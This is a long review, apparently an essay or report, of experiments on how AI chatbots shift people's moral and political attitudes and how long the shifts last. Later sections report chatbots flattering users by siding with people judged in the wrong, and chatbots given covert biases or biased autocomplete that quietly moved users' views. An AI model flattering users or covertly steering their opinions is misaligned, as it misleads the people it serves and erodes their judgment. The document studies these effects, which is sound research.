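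If AI raises support for animal welfare in surveys, people won't necessarily treat animals better. An increase in petition signatures doesn't show that more people have come to care about animals, either. To find out whether moral views and conduct have changed together, researchers would have to measure both in the same people, preferably using actions that take more effort than typing in an email address.

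### Do moral issues move less than technical ones?

The published results don't clearly separate AI's effect on attitudes to moral issues from its effect on attitudes to technical ones. Hackenburg and colleagues' 707 statements covered moral issues such as drug policy, prison reform and wildlife protection, and technical ones such as mortgage rates and railways. But their tables break the effects down by model, instruction and training method, not by issue.

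In the first petition experiment, the effects were fairly consistent across the eight causes, which included pig welfare, asylum and the voting system. That counts against a very large difference between moral and technical causes. However, each petition had only about 1,000 people, a fifth of them in the control group, so the estimated effect on signing any one petition could be off by as much as 8 percentage points. It's also hard to call any of the causes purely technical, since even the voting system petition, which asked for seats in parliament to match how people vote, is partly about fairness.

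In Canada and Poland, the size of the effect varied with the policy issue that people discussed. But participants chose the issue that mattered most to them, and people who choose immigration may differ in many ways from people who choose taxes. Lin and colleagues measured which candidate people preferred, not what they thought about the issue.

In the psychedelics experiment, strong opponents of the measure moved by 14.8 points, close to the 15.2 points that British participants moved on issues where they had disagreed with the chatbot's position. This gives no sign that drug policy is unusually resistant to persuasion. But the comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models, questions and countries. Much of the debate about psychedelics also concerns medical facts, such as whether the drugs help people with depression, so a chatbot has plenty of facts to use even though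 the issue is morally charged.

AI's effect on people's attitudes may depend more on how familiar they are with an issue than on how much the issue involves morality. If chatbots persuade mainly by giving people new information, they should have little effect on views about abortion, since most people have heard the main arguments many times. They could have a much larger effect on views about a moral question few people have considered, such as whether it's wrong to farm shrimp in crowded ponds.

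Researchers could test whether moral issues are harder to move by asking a separate group of people to rate each of the 707 statements on how far it is a question of right and wrong, and on how well they already know the arguments. If moral issues are harder to move, the effects should be smaller for statements rated more strongly as questions of right and wrong, even when the arguments are equally familiar.

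## How much of a shift is left after months?

About a seventh of AI's effect on policy attitudes was left after five to ten months in the longest large follow-up so far, which came from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. Follow-ups on more morally charged issues, such as transgender rights and the sale of kidneys, were mostly shorter, and their estimates are much rougher. Together, the studies suggest that a shift fades quickly in the first weeks and slowly after that. This pattern would also explain most of the high retention in the two-week dilemma studies.

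### Ten months after the conversation

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 6,923 people to chat by text without telling them whether their partner was a human or an AI. In three of the four experiments, participants discussed one of ten policy stances, typically for 14 minutes. The researchers told the AI persuaders, leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by giving information.

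The human persuaders were about as strong as the researchers could make them. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after seeing what the AI would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved attitudes compared with a control conversation.

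| Persuader | Immediate effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers (132) | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

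Someone facing 37 claims in 14 minutes has little time to think any of them through, which could have made AI's effects fade faster.

In September 2026, the researchers asked participants for their views again. From the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people answered, typically ten months after their conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (range −1.1 to 1.9), which is indistinguishable from zero.

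There is no sign that AI's persuasive effects fade faster than humans', and no good evidence that they fade more slowly. AI was still 1.5 points ahead (range 0.5 to 2.4), but its lead was larger at the start, so it would probably still be ahead if both effects had faded at the same rate. If each effect had kept 14% of its initial size, AI's would be 1.8 points and the humans' 1.0, and that 0.8-point lead is within the range.

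Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't registered the follow-up in advance. This matters because the low end of the range for AI is only 0.4 points, so a slightly different analysis might not have found an effect. But they used the same statistical models they had registered for the main experiments, with the later ratings in place of the originals, which left them less room to choose a favourable analysis.

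In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

The donation result doesn't show that effects on behaviour fade faster than effects on attitudes. AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence at the follow-up, with a range from −2.2 to 5.0. Even at the top of that range, about two-thirds of the lead had gone. But if the lead had faded only as much as the attitude effects did, about 2 pence would have been left, and the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish 2 pence from zero.

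### Prejudice, kidney sales and Ukraine

The ten British policy stances weren't chosen for their moral content, so shifts on more clearly moral issues could last longer.

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to discuss transgender rights with GPT-4o or to have no conversation. The chatbot tailored its arguments to the moral values people had expressed in a questionnaire. For example, it might cite medical associations to someone who valued authority, and religious teaching on human dignity to someone who valued purity.

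Just after the conversation, people felt 3.9 points warmer towards transgender people than the control group did. A week later the difference was 1.7 points (range −0.7 to 4.7). The effect on willingness to take action, such as signing a petition, fell from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04, but the effect on support for equal rights and legal protections stayed at 0.09 standard deviations.

Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains diminished within a week. That conclusion fits the results for warmth and willingness to act, but not those for support for legal protections. So few people returned that the effect on support for legal protections may have lasted completely or disappeared.

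Dropouts make even the immediate effects uncertain. In the first session, 12.2% of people assigned to the chatbot dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If they left because they disliked the chatbot's argument, the people who stayed would have been more sympathetic to it to begin with. The researchers adjusted for this and still found immediate effects, but under worst-case assumptions only the effect on willingness to act remained. More than half of each group then missed the follow-up.

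A similar experiment on immigration found a clearer lasting effect. It used deep canvassing, a long, non-judgmental conversation in which the canvasser asks about people's experiences and shares personal stories. *Deep canvassing using AI* reports that these conversations, when held by an AI, slightly reduced prejudice against immigrants and slightly increased support for pro-immigration policies, and that 30–40% of these effects remained five weeks later.

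A newer version of the paper, *Deep Canvassing using AI reduces prejudice toward undocumented immigrants*, suggests that more of the effect on prejudice remained. It reports an immediate effect of d = 0.12 and a reduction of 2.56 points after five weeks, on a scale from 0 to 100. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the immediate effect would be 3 points, so about 85% of it would have remained. The standard deviation can't be much above 50 on a 100-point scale, so at least about 43% of the effect remained if both figures refer to the same scale. The reduction after five weeks would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.005).

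*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025) followed people for 18 weeks, longer than any other study of a mainly moral question. The 632 Americans in its first study rated their attitude to a legal market in kidneys from 1 to 9. Most of them spent about four minutes with a chatbot that argued for such a market, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. The chatbot argued from outcomes, from people's right to control their own bodies, from emotion, or with a story. In one story, a woman called Leila needs a transplant, but a traveller willing to sell her his kidney has to leave because the sale is illegal.

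All four kinds of argument worked at first. Compared with the control group, the overall effect was d = 0.42 just after the conversation, 0.26 after one week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after 18 weeks. The last two aren't distinguishable from zero.

According to the abstract, though, the change persisted at 18 weeks, and only stories still worked at seven weeks. The first claim is based on comparing people's later ratings with their own first ratings, not with the control group's. The second is based on testing each kind of argument separately. At seven weeks, the change was just significant for stories (d = 0.22, p = 0.045) and just missed significance for arguments from outcomes (d = 0.19, p = 0.08). The effects are nearly the same size, and a direct test found no sign that the groups differed (p = 0.77). By 18 weeks, neither change was significant, and the one for outcomes was very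 slightly larger. So there's no good evidence that the effect of stories lasts longest.

The kidney study is too imprecise to show how much of the shift remained at 18 weeks. By then, ratings had risen by 0.32 steps in the chatbot groups and fallen by 0.04 in the control group, a gap of 0.36 steps. That is more than half of the initial shift of nearly 0.6 steps. But the test result implies a range for the gap from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the effect could have vanished or lasted in full.

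Sheen's second study added free trade as a topic and followed people for only a week. Over that week, the effect across both topics fell from a d of 0.36 to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. The shift on free trade was about as large as the one on kidneys, although people had presumably thought more about trade beforehand.

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a chatbot tried to move 811 Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on US support for Ukraine, whichever side they started on. In the treatment group, 33% moved closer to the middle, compared with 9% of the control group. This gap probably overstates the chatbot's effect, because the control group talked to a chatbot told to make them more confident in their existing view.

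About a month later, Walter asked the same question in a survey that looked unrelated, with a different researcher name, a new design and filler questions. About 70% of the participants took part, and the effect was still significant. People who don't realise a survey is connected to the experiment have no reason to give the answer the experimenter wanted, so this is better evidence of a real change in opinion than an ordinary follow-up.

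### The retention figures together

The table below also includes *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), in which an AI tried to make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The study adds another two-week result, though intellectual humility isn't a moral attitude.

| Interval | Topic | Sample | Outcome | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
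| 1 week | Transgender rights (Crabtree and colleagues) | 1,155 US adults | Warmth | 43% |
| 1 week | Transgender rights (Crabtree and colleagues) | 1,155 US adults | Support for legal protections | About 100% |
| 1 week | Transgender rights (Crabtree and colleagues) | 1,155 US adults | Willingness to act | 19% |
| 1 week | Kidney markets (Sheen) | 499 US adults | Support | 62% |
| 1 week | Kidney markets and free trade (Sheen) | 678 US adults | Support | 36% |
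| 2 weeks | Dilemmas about harm (Lyu and colleagues) | 124 people | Utilitarian inclination | 74% |
| 2 weeks | Dilemmas about harm (Lyu and colleagues) | 124 people | Deontological inclination | 59% |
| 2 weeks | Everyday wrongs (Teng and colleagues) | 45 people | Movement in the chatbot's direction | 120%, probably inflated |
| 2 weeks | Intellectual humility | 400 people | Humility score | About 100% |
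| 1 month | Ukraine (Walter) | About 570 US adults | Distance from the middle | Above zero |
| 1 month | Policy issues (the 2025 study) | British adults | Agreement | 36–42% |
| Over 1 month | Trump or Harris | US adults | Preference | 26%, could be zero |
| 5 weeks | Immigration (AI deep canvassing) | About 1,100 US adults at the start | Prejudice and policy support | 30–40%, possibly more |
| 5–6 weeks | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | US believers | Belief | Above zero |
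| 7 weeks | Kidney markets (Sheen) | 449 US adults | Support | 33%, could be zero |
| 2 months | Conspiracy theories | US believers | Belief | About 100% |
| 18 weeks | Kidney markets (Sheen) | 350 US adults | Support | 31%, could be zero |
| 4.5 months | Donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | UK charity experiment | Pence given | Not detectable |
| 5–10 months | Policy issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 2,782 people | Agreement | 14% |

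Most of these percentages are very uncertain. The estimate for warmth towards transgender people is 43%, but the true figure could be anything from zero to 100%. Even for intellectual humility, where the measured effect didn't shrink, the true effect could have fallen by nearly half.

Some of the percentages also aren't strictly comparable. The kidney figures divide one Cohen's d by another, which exaggerates the loss if people's changes become more varied over time, as they seem to have done here. This is why retention at 18 weeks is 31% measured by Cohen's d but over half measured in points on the scale. The transgender figures compare everyone who finished the first session with the smaller group who came back.

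Still, across the larger studies of political attitudes, roughly a third to two-fifths of the effect remained after a month, and about a seventh remained after most of a year.

### Fast at first, then slow

In the simplest model of fading, an effect loses the same share of what remains every month. If 40% is left after one month, 16% should be left after two months, 6.4% after three and about 0.01% after ten. A shift of 12.9 points would then have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months, but the actual figure was 1.9 points. Participants whose conversation was only five months earlier would have kept about 1% of the shift, which is also too little to explain that figure.

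The model also fails when we work backward from the ten-month result. For 14% of the shift to remain after ten months, people would have to keep 82% of the remaining shift each month, about twice the share that the 2025 policy study found after one month.

A better fit is a curve that falls quickly and then levels off:

E(t) = E0 [f + (1 − f) exp(−t/T)]

Here E0 is the immediate effect, t is the time in months, f is the share that never fades, and T sets how quickly the rest does. Setting f to 0.14 and T to 0.8 months roughly matches both results. With these values, half of the fading part disappears about every 17 days, which gives:

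| Time since the conversation | Share left | What is left of 12.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 79% | 10.1 |
| 2 weeks | 62% | 8.0 |
| 1 month | 39% | 5.0 |
| 2 months | 21% | 2.7 |
| 10 months | 14% | 1.8 |

This curve is only an illustration. Its two numbers come from two studies with different AI models, issues and participants, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can easily fit two results. The effects in the expert study may simply have been more durable than those in the earlier one, fading at a steady 18% a month.

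The kidney study gives a little independent support for the curve, because Sheen measured the same group four times. The effect fell steeply in the first week, from a d of 0.42 to 0.26, but was still 0.14 after seven weeks. If it had kept shrinking by the same proportion each week, it would have been about 0.01 by then. But the seven-week estimate is too imprecise to rule out a value that low.

It's also unclear whether any of the shift is permanent. A curve with no permanent part, in which the share left after t months is (1 + t)^(−1.32), also gives 40% after one month. It gives 4% after ten months, which is within the range for the expert study, but only 0.2% after ten years. To tell the two curves apart, researchers would need to ask the same people again after two or three years.

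The averages also don't show who kept the change. A retention of 14% could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of their shift, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the rest went back to their old view. These cases would look different in a survey that counts how many people take each side, because almost nobody changes sides if everyone keeps only a point or two.

The evidence is mixed on whether forgetting explains the early loss. In Sheen's second study, people wrote down an argument they remembered from the week before. How accurately they remembered it was unrelated to how much their attitude had changed (r = −0.01). People who said they remembered the conversation vividly had changed slightly more (r = 0.12), but perhaps they remembered it vividly because it had changed their mind. So people may keep a new attitude after forgetting the reasons for it, or return to their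 old one while still remembering those reasons.

The curve doesn't fit the data on belief in conspiracy theories. It predicts that about a fifth of the effect would be left after two months, but belief hadn't measurably recovered by then. So the curve shouldn't be used for factual beliefs, or for moral attitudes that changed only because a factual belief did.

### Why do the dilemma studies report higher retention?

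Lyu and colleagues measured retention after two weeks, and this shorter interval could explain the whole difference between their results of 74% and 59% and the 14% measured after a longer one. The curve predicts 62% retention at two weeks, although it uses no data from dilemmas.

Small samples make the dilemma results hard to interpret. If we take the immediate effect as exact, Lyu and colleagues' retention could be from about 40% to 110% for utilitarian inclination and from about 20% to 100% for deontological inclination. In Teng and colleagues' even smaller study, the gap between moral and neutral conversations on the persuasion index rose from 0.107 to 0.128, which gives the 120% in the table. This probably isn't a real increase, because the index counts drift towards the middle of the scale as persuasion.

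The shift may also have lasted partly because people remembered their earlier answers to the same 20 dilemmas. The policy researchers repeated their questions too, but a yes or no about a dramatic story is probably easier to remember than whether you put a slider at 60 or 70. After ten months, though, few people would remember either kind of answer.

Shifts in moral principles could still last longer than shifts in policy attitudes. A person who has come to think that outcomes matter more than rules could apply this to many decisions, and each use might reinforce it. People also hear news and arguments about policies, while hardly anyone has to defend their view on trolley problems. However, a view that nobody challenges may last only because it plays no part in the person's life.

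Nobody seems to have measured a change in people's judgments about moral dilemmas after more than two weeks. Researchers could randomly assign participants to discuss either dilemmas or policies, then ask all of them about both after two weeks and again after six months.

### Do changes made by people last longer?

Some human conversations seem to have had longer-lasting effects than the conversations in the expert study. In the best-known example, Broockman and Kalla's 2016 field experiment, canvassers went door to door talking with people about transgender rights. According to Crabtree and colleagues, these brief conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. In *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) call in-person deep canvassing the "gold standard" for durably changing attitudes on polarizing topics.

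Deep canvassing has also shifted attitudes on criminal justice. In the field experiment *Can deep canvassing promote anti carceral attitudes*, half of the deep canvassing conversations discussed anti-Black racism explicitly and half left race out. The researchers surveyed people three times afterwards and found that both kinds raised support for jailing fewer people, compared with placebo conversations. The placebo comparison matters because people who will talk to a stranger at the door may differ from people who won't.

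But the human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, including 19 professional canvassers, had no detectable effect after five to ten months. This doesn't contradict the doorstep results, because the interval was longer, the conversations were typed, and the topics were policies rather than feelings about a group of people. In addition, the canvassers were fundraisers, and nothing suggests they used deep canvassing.

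The difference might come from meeting in person, exchanging stories, or being listened to without judgment. Listening alone may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

Stories look more promising. In the newer immigration paper, the strongest predictor of attitude change was an exchange in which the AI asked about the person's experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI told them about a particular immigrant. Exchanges that only gave information didn't predict change, whereas in the policy studies information seems to account for most of the change. The immigration finding is a correlation, and people who answer openly may be easier to persuade anyway.

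So AI may be able to reproduce some of what makes deep canvassing last, but the evidence is mixed. Crabtree and colleagues also modelled their chatbot on deep canvassing and found no clear effect after a week. None of these studies followed up people who had the same deep canvassing conversation, on the same topic, with either a human or an AI, so we can't say that the effects of human canvassing last longer.

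Simple conformity sets a much lower standard for how long a shift should last, since its effect disappeared within about three days in the study that Teng and colleagues cite. That makes sense if people had learned only what others thought and had no new reason to agree. AI conversations about policy still had clear effects after a month, so they must do more than apply pressure to conform.

The shift from a single piece of advice may not last. In the bridge dilemma, ChatGPT's advice changed people's judgments even when it gave no reasons, which looks a lot like conformity. If it was conformity, a follow-up would probably find most people back at their original verdict within a week.

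## Does ordinary AI use shift moral views?

Researchers told most of the chatbots in these experiments to persuade, but most people use AI to help them write, look things up or get advice. This ordinary use seems to shift their views much less. In one large, preregistered test, chatbots that were not told to persuade had no detectable effect on attitudes to gun control, immigration, policing or taxes. Other studies found modest effects, mostly on less familiar subjects.

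Flattery may matter more. When a chatbot takes someone's side in a quarrel, that person ends up more certain they were right and less willing to make up than if it had criticised them. But flattery confirms what each person already thinks, so it could strengthen many people's views without changing the public's average.

### Biased autocomplete

Writing assistants fall somewhere between instructed persuasion and ordinary use. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers deliberately biased the assistant, but it only offered to finish people's sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the assistant offered to add that it should be illegal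 because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

The first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) had 1,485 people write a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others could press the tab key to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring standardised tests. The rest read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions.

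Afterwards, people who had received suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who had written unaided. That equals about 12 points on a 100-point scale, a little more than the average for AIs instructed to persuade in the largest policy study. The effect is clearly not trivial, though the topics and questions differ too much for a close comparison.

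The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. At least the first two are plainly moral questions. The researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their views weeks earlier. Those who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their earlier views towards its position, while the control group's views didn't change.

Suggestions influenced people more than the fixed list did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that people were partly persuaded by their own writing. Someone who has written three sentences against the death penalty may adjust their opinion to match, infer their opinion from the essay, or have those arguments fresh in mind. The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations. People may also read a suggestion more closely than a list because it appears when they are looking for their next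 words.

About 30% of participants accepted no suggestions, and according to both press reports, even their attitudes shifted. Williams-Ceci's own wording is that attitudes shifted "even including" them, which might mean only that they were counted in the average. These participants also chose to reject the suggestions, so comparing them with the control group isn't fully randomized. But people who disagreed with the AI were probably the most likely to reject its suggestions, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

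*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an earlier experiment, found that a biased assistant changed both what people wrote in a mock social media post and how they answered a later survey. Even people who spent five minutes on five sentences wrote posts closer to the assistant's view, so haste can't fully explain the effect.

Neither a warning about the assistant's bias beforehand nor an explanation straight afterwards reduced the shift. The researchers had expected both to help, because about three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. In the experiment on factual misconceptions mentioned earlier, a strong warning about political bias did make a chatbot less persuasive. People may find it easier to discount an opponent's argument than a sentence they have partly written themselves.

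Talking with a chatbot that has a hidden bias can also shift people's opinions. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly told chatbots to respond as, for example, a radical left-wing Democrat. Participants asked the chatbots about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage, and the participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's slant.

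### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

Commercial chatbots often write persuasively even when nobody asks them to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) examined what five models wrote in everyday conversations and found persuasive techniques, mostly appeals to logic or numbers, in nearly all of them. The study didn't measure whether anyone's views changed.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured this in 1,523 Americans in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. Each person said whether they supported or opposed four proposals, one each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before most of these answers, they chatted with an AI model about the proposal for three minutes. For each topic, the researchers picked the models that had given the most liberal or most conservative answers in earlier tests. They told some models to argue for one side, and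 told others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

Without an instruction to argue, the models' effect was −0.2 percentage points, which is practically zero. The instruction made it 10.6 points larger. Judging by how the paper converts its other results into percentage points, the true effect without the instruction was probably between about −1.8 and 1.4. This range excludes the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

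This comparison alone couldn't rule out that all the models pushed people in the same direction. If the liberal and conservative models had both moved people equally to the left, the difference between them would have been zero. But people who chatted with either set of models gave answers that didn't differ detectably from those of people who had no chat or a deliberately balanced one. A large shared effect is therefore unlikely, though a shift of a few percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

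The models' leanings may also have rarely shown in the conversations. Only 50% of the natural conversations ended on the side the model had favoured in the earlier tests, compared with 60% when the researchers told it to argue for that side. And a yes-or-no answer after three minutes would not show a shift from strong to mild opposition.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a longer experiment, did find an effect. In it, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Most discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting systems and rules for chatbots, while the control group discussed travel. The researchers asked the models to act as discussion partners, not persuaders, and the policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

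Individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the political questions, and by 1.30 points for the questions about chatbots. These averages don't measure how much people were persuaded, because they ignore the direction of change and include people who would have answered differently the second time anyway. For example, if two people each moved one point in opposite directions, their average change would be one, not zero.

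The better evidence is that the chatbot conversations tended to move average opinion on a proposal in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. In these polls, randomly chosen citizens read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. There was no sign of this pattern in the control group, so the content of the conversations probably mattered.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Aldahoul and colleagues. The conversations were three times as long, and the rating scale could pick up smaller changes. Many of the topics, such as ranked-choice voting, were also less familiar than gun control.

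Participants' unfamiliarity with the topic may also explain why a study of AI-written history found an effect. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, by Shu, Karell and colleagues. They had 1,912 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968, events they chose because few people know much about them. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Everyone then answered questions about strikes and about teaching social justice in schools, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

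Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the AI summaries 3.57, a difference equivalent to 2.5 points out of 100. The facts in the AI summaries were accurate, so the difference must come from something like framing or emphasis. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4o made its readers more liberal or Wikipedia made its readers more conservative. Karell calls the effects modest and thinks the study would probably have found no effect if it had used well-known events such as the September 11 attacks.

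Most of these questions are political, and only some are clearly moral. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues comes closer to an everyday moral choice. ChatGPT also had no instruction to persuade in that experiment, which found no significant change in what people gave.

### Do different models lean the same way?

Aldahoul and colleagues found that the answers of most current models tend to lean in the same political direction, so any effects on users' views are unlikely to cancel out across a population.

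The researchers asked five other models political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Three AI judges then classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral, in the American sense. The table covers 883 questions.

| Model | Liberal answers | Conservative answers | Net liberal lean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 12.8% | 6.5% | 6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20.4% | 13.4% | 7.1 |
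| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.6% | 4.1% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.6% | 2.8% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 20.9% | 2.9% | 18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 29.6% | 6.0% | 23.5 |

The models leaned the same way most consistently on morally charged topics such as criminal justice reform, racial equality and economic inequality. Grok was more mixed, leaning conservative on war and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice.

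Most answers from every model were neutral, though, and the judges often disagreed with one another. All three judges came from companies whose models they were judging, which could have distorted the comparison between models.

The lean seems to come largely from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after this training. The raw versions' survey answers were mostly near the political centre, while the finished assistants answered much like strong Democrats. Developers could therefore probably change the lean, and a later version of the same chatbot might shift people's views less, or in a different direction.

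Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how their six models changed people's views. This similarity doesn't require a political bias. If the models all give people the same relevant facts about an unfamiliar policy, many people may move in the same direction, as they do in a deliberative poll.

### When the chatbot takes your side

Many people ask chatbots about their own conduct, and the main influence in those conversations may be sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster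 in 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments on how this affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after flattery than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

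| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply was labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In real conflicts, people felt more in the right after flattery than after criticism, by the equivalent of about 17 points out of 100, and were less willing to repair the conflict, by about 8 points. In letters to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after flattery.

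However, as in the trolley experiments, nobody received a neutral reply, so these numbers measure the gap between two opposing influences. Cheng and colleagues left one out partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, an ordinary neutral answer might have much the same effect as flattery, and much of the gap might come from the criticism.

Of the two chatbots, the flattering one is more like the AI people ordinarily use, since it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. There is no comparison with people who thought about the conflict alone or talked to a friend.

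The experiments also measured people's judgments of their own conduct, not their general moral attitudes. Someone may become surer that she was right to skip her sister's wedding without changing her view of family obligations. If a chatbot excuses her every time, she might eventually think such obligations matter less, but an experiment with a single conversation can't test that.

People rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them. Labelling a reply as AI-written made people trust it less but didn't weaken its effect, which fits the earlier finding that advice can sway people even when they distrust the adviser.

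Flattery may affect political attitudes too. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. The topics included gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports the researchers' conclusion that people's preference for sycophantic chatbots may create "echo chambers" that make people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

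### Moving everyone or confirming everyone

A shared lean and flattery can shift individual people's views by the same amount but affect the public very differently. Suppose half of a population rates its support for letting prisoners vote at 30 out of 100, and the other half at 70. The table shows what happens if AI moves everyone by 3 points.

| | Opponents | Supporters | Average | Gap between the groups |
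|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| After a shared lean towards support | 33 | 73 | 53 | 40 |
| After flattery | 27 | 73 | 50 | 46 |

The shared lean raises the average without changing the gap between the two sides. Flattery widens that gap but leaves the average the same, so a survey that reports only the average would miss its effect. A count of how many people take each side would miss it too, because flattery moves people further toward the side they already take.

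Flattery leaves the average unchanged only if the two sides balance. If 70% of people are supporters, the average starts at 58. Moving supporters up by 3 points and opponents down by 3 raises it to 59.2, so flattery moves the average slightly further toward the majority's view. The net direction, which measures how much the influence pushes different people the same way, is then 0.4 (1.2 divided by 3). It is 1 for a shared lean and 0 for flattery in the evenly split population.

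Both patterns could occur in the same conversations. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, average opinion moved in a consistent direction, but people's answers became slightly more spread out. Deliberative polls, by contrast, had brought people closer together. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. But the increase in spread wasn't significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), and Democrats and Republicans didn't move measurably further apart, which they probably would have done if the chatbots had been flattering both sides.

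Flattery could also weaken a chatbot's tendency to move its users in the same direction. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an experiment in which 266 people debated controversial topics, examined how users and the model influence each other. If a chatbot drifts towards each user's opinion as they talk, people who disagree with it will see less of its own lean.

### Weeks and months of use

Williams-Ceci, Aldahoul, Hewitt, Cheng and their colleagues all measured effects immediately after a single session, so their results don't show how long any shift lasts or whether consulting the same assistant every day makes it larger.

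Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade, but note that repeated use of an assistant could renew a small shift before it disappears. Karell also suggests that small effects might accumulate. This could happen with unfamiliar subjects, where some studies found an effect. But if one ordinary conversation about gun control has no effect, repeated conversations may have none either.

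The three-month study of military cadets with a robot adviser came closer to long-term use, but it tested whether they followed advice on one dilemma, not whether their moral views changed over that time.

A study could test whether ordinary AI use shifts moral views by randomly assigning people assistants that differ in how much they favor one side or flatter the user, and measuring people's moral attitudes before, during and after several months of use. Comparing heavy and light users wouldn't settle the question, because their views may have differed to begin with.

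Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the true shift is 2.5 points, like the difference between the AI and Wikipedia summaries, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25. For an 80% chance of detecting the shift, each group would need about 16 × (25 / 2.5)² = 1,600 people. Asking everyone's views beforehand would reduce this to about 900, if first and later ratings correlated at 0.66, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. A trial with 100 people in each group would probably miss a shift of that size.

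## How large would the shift be across a population?

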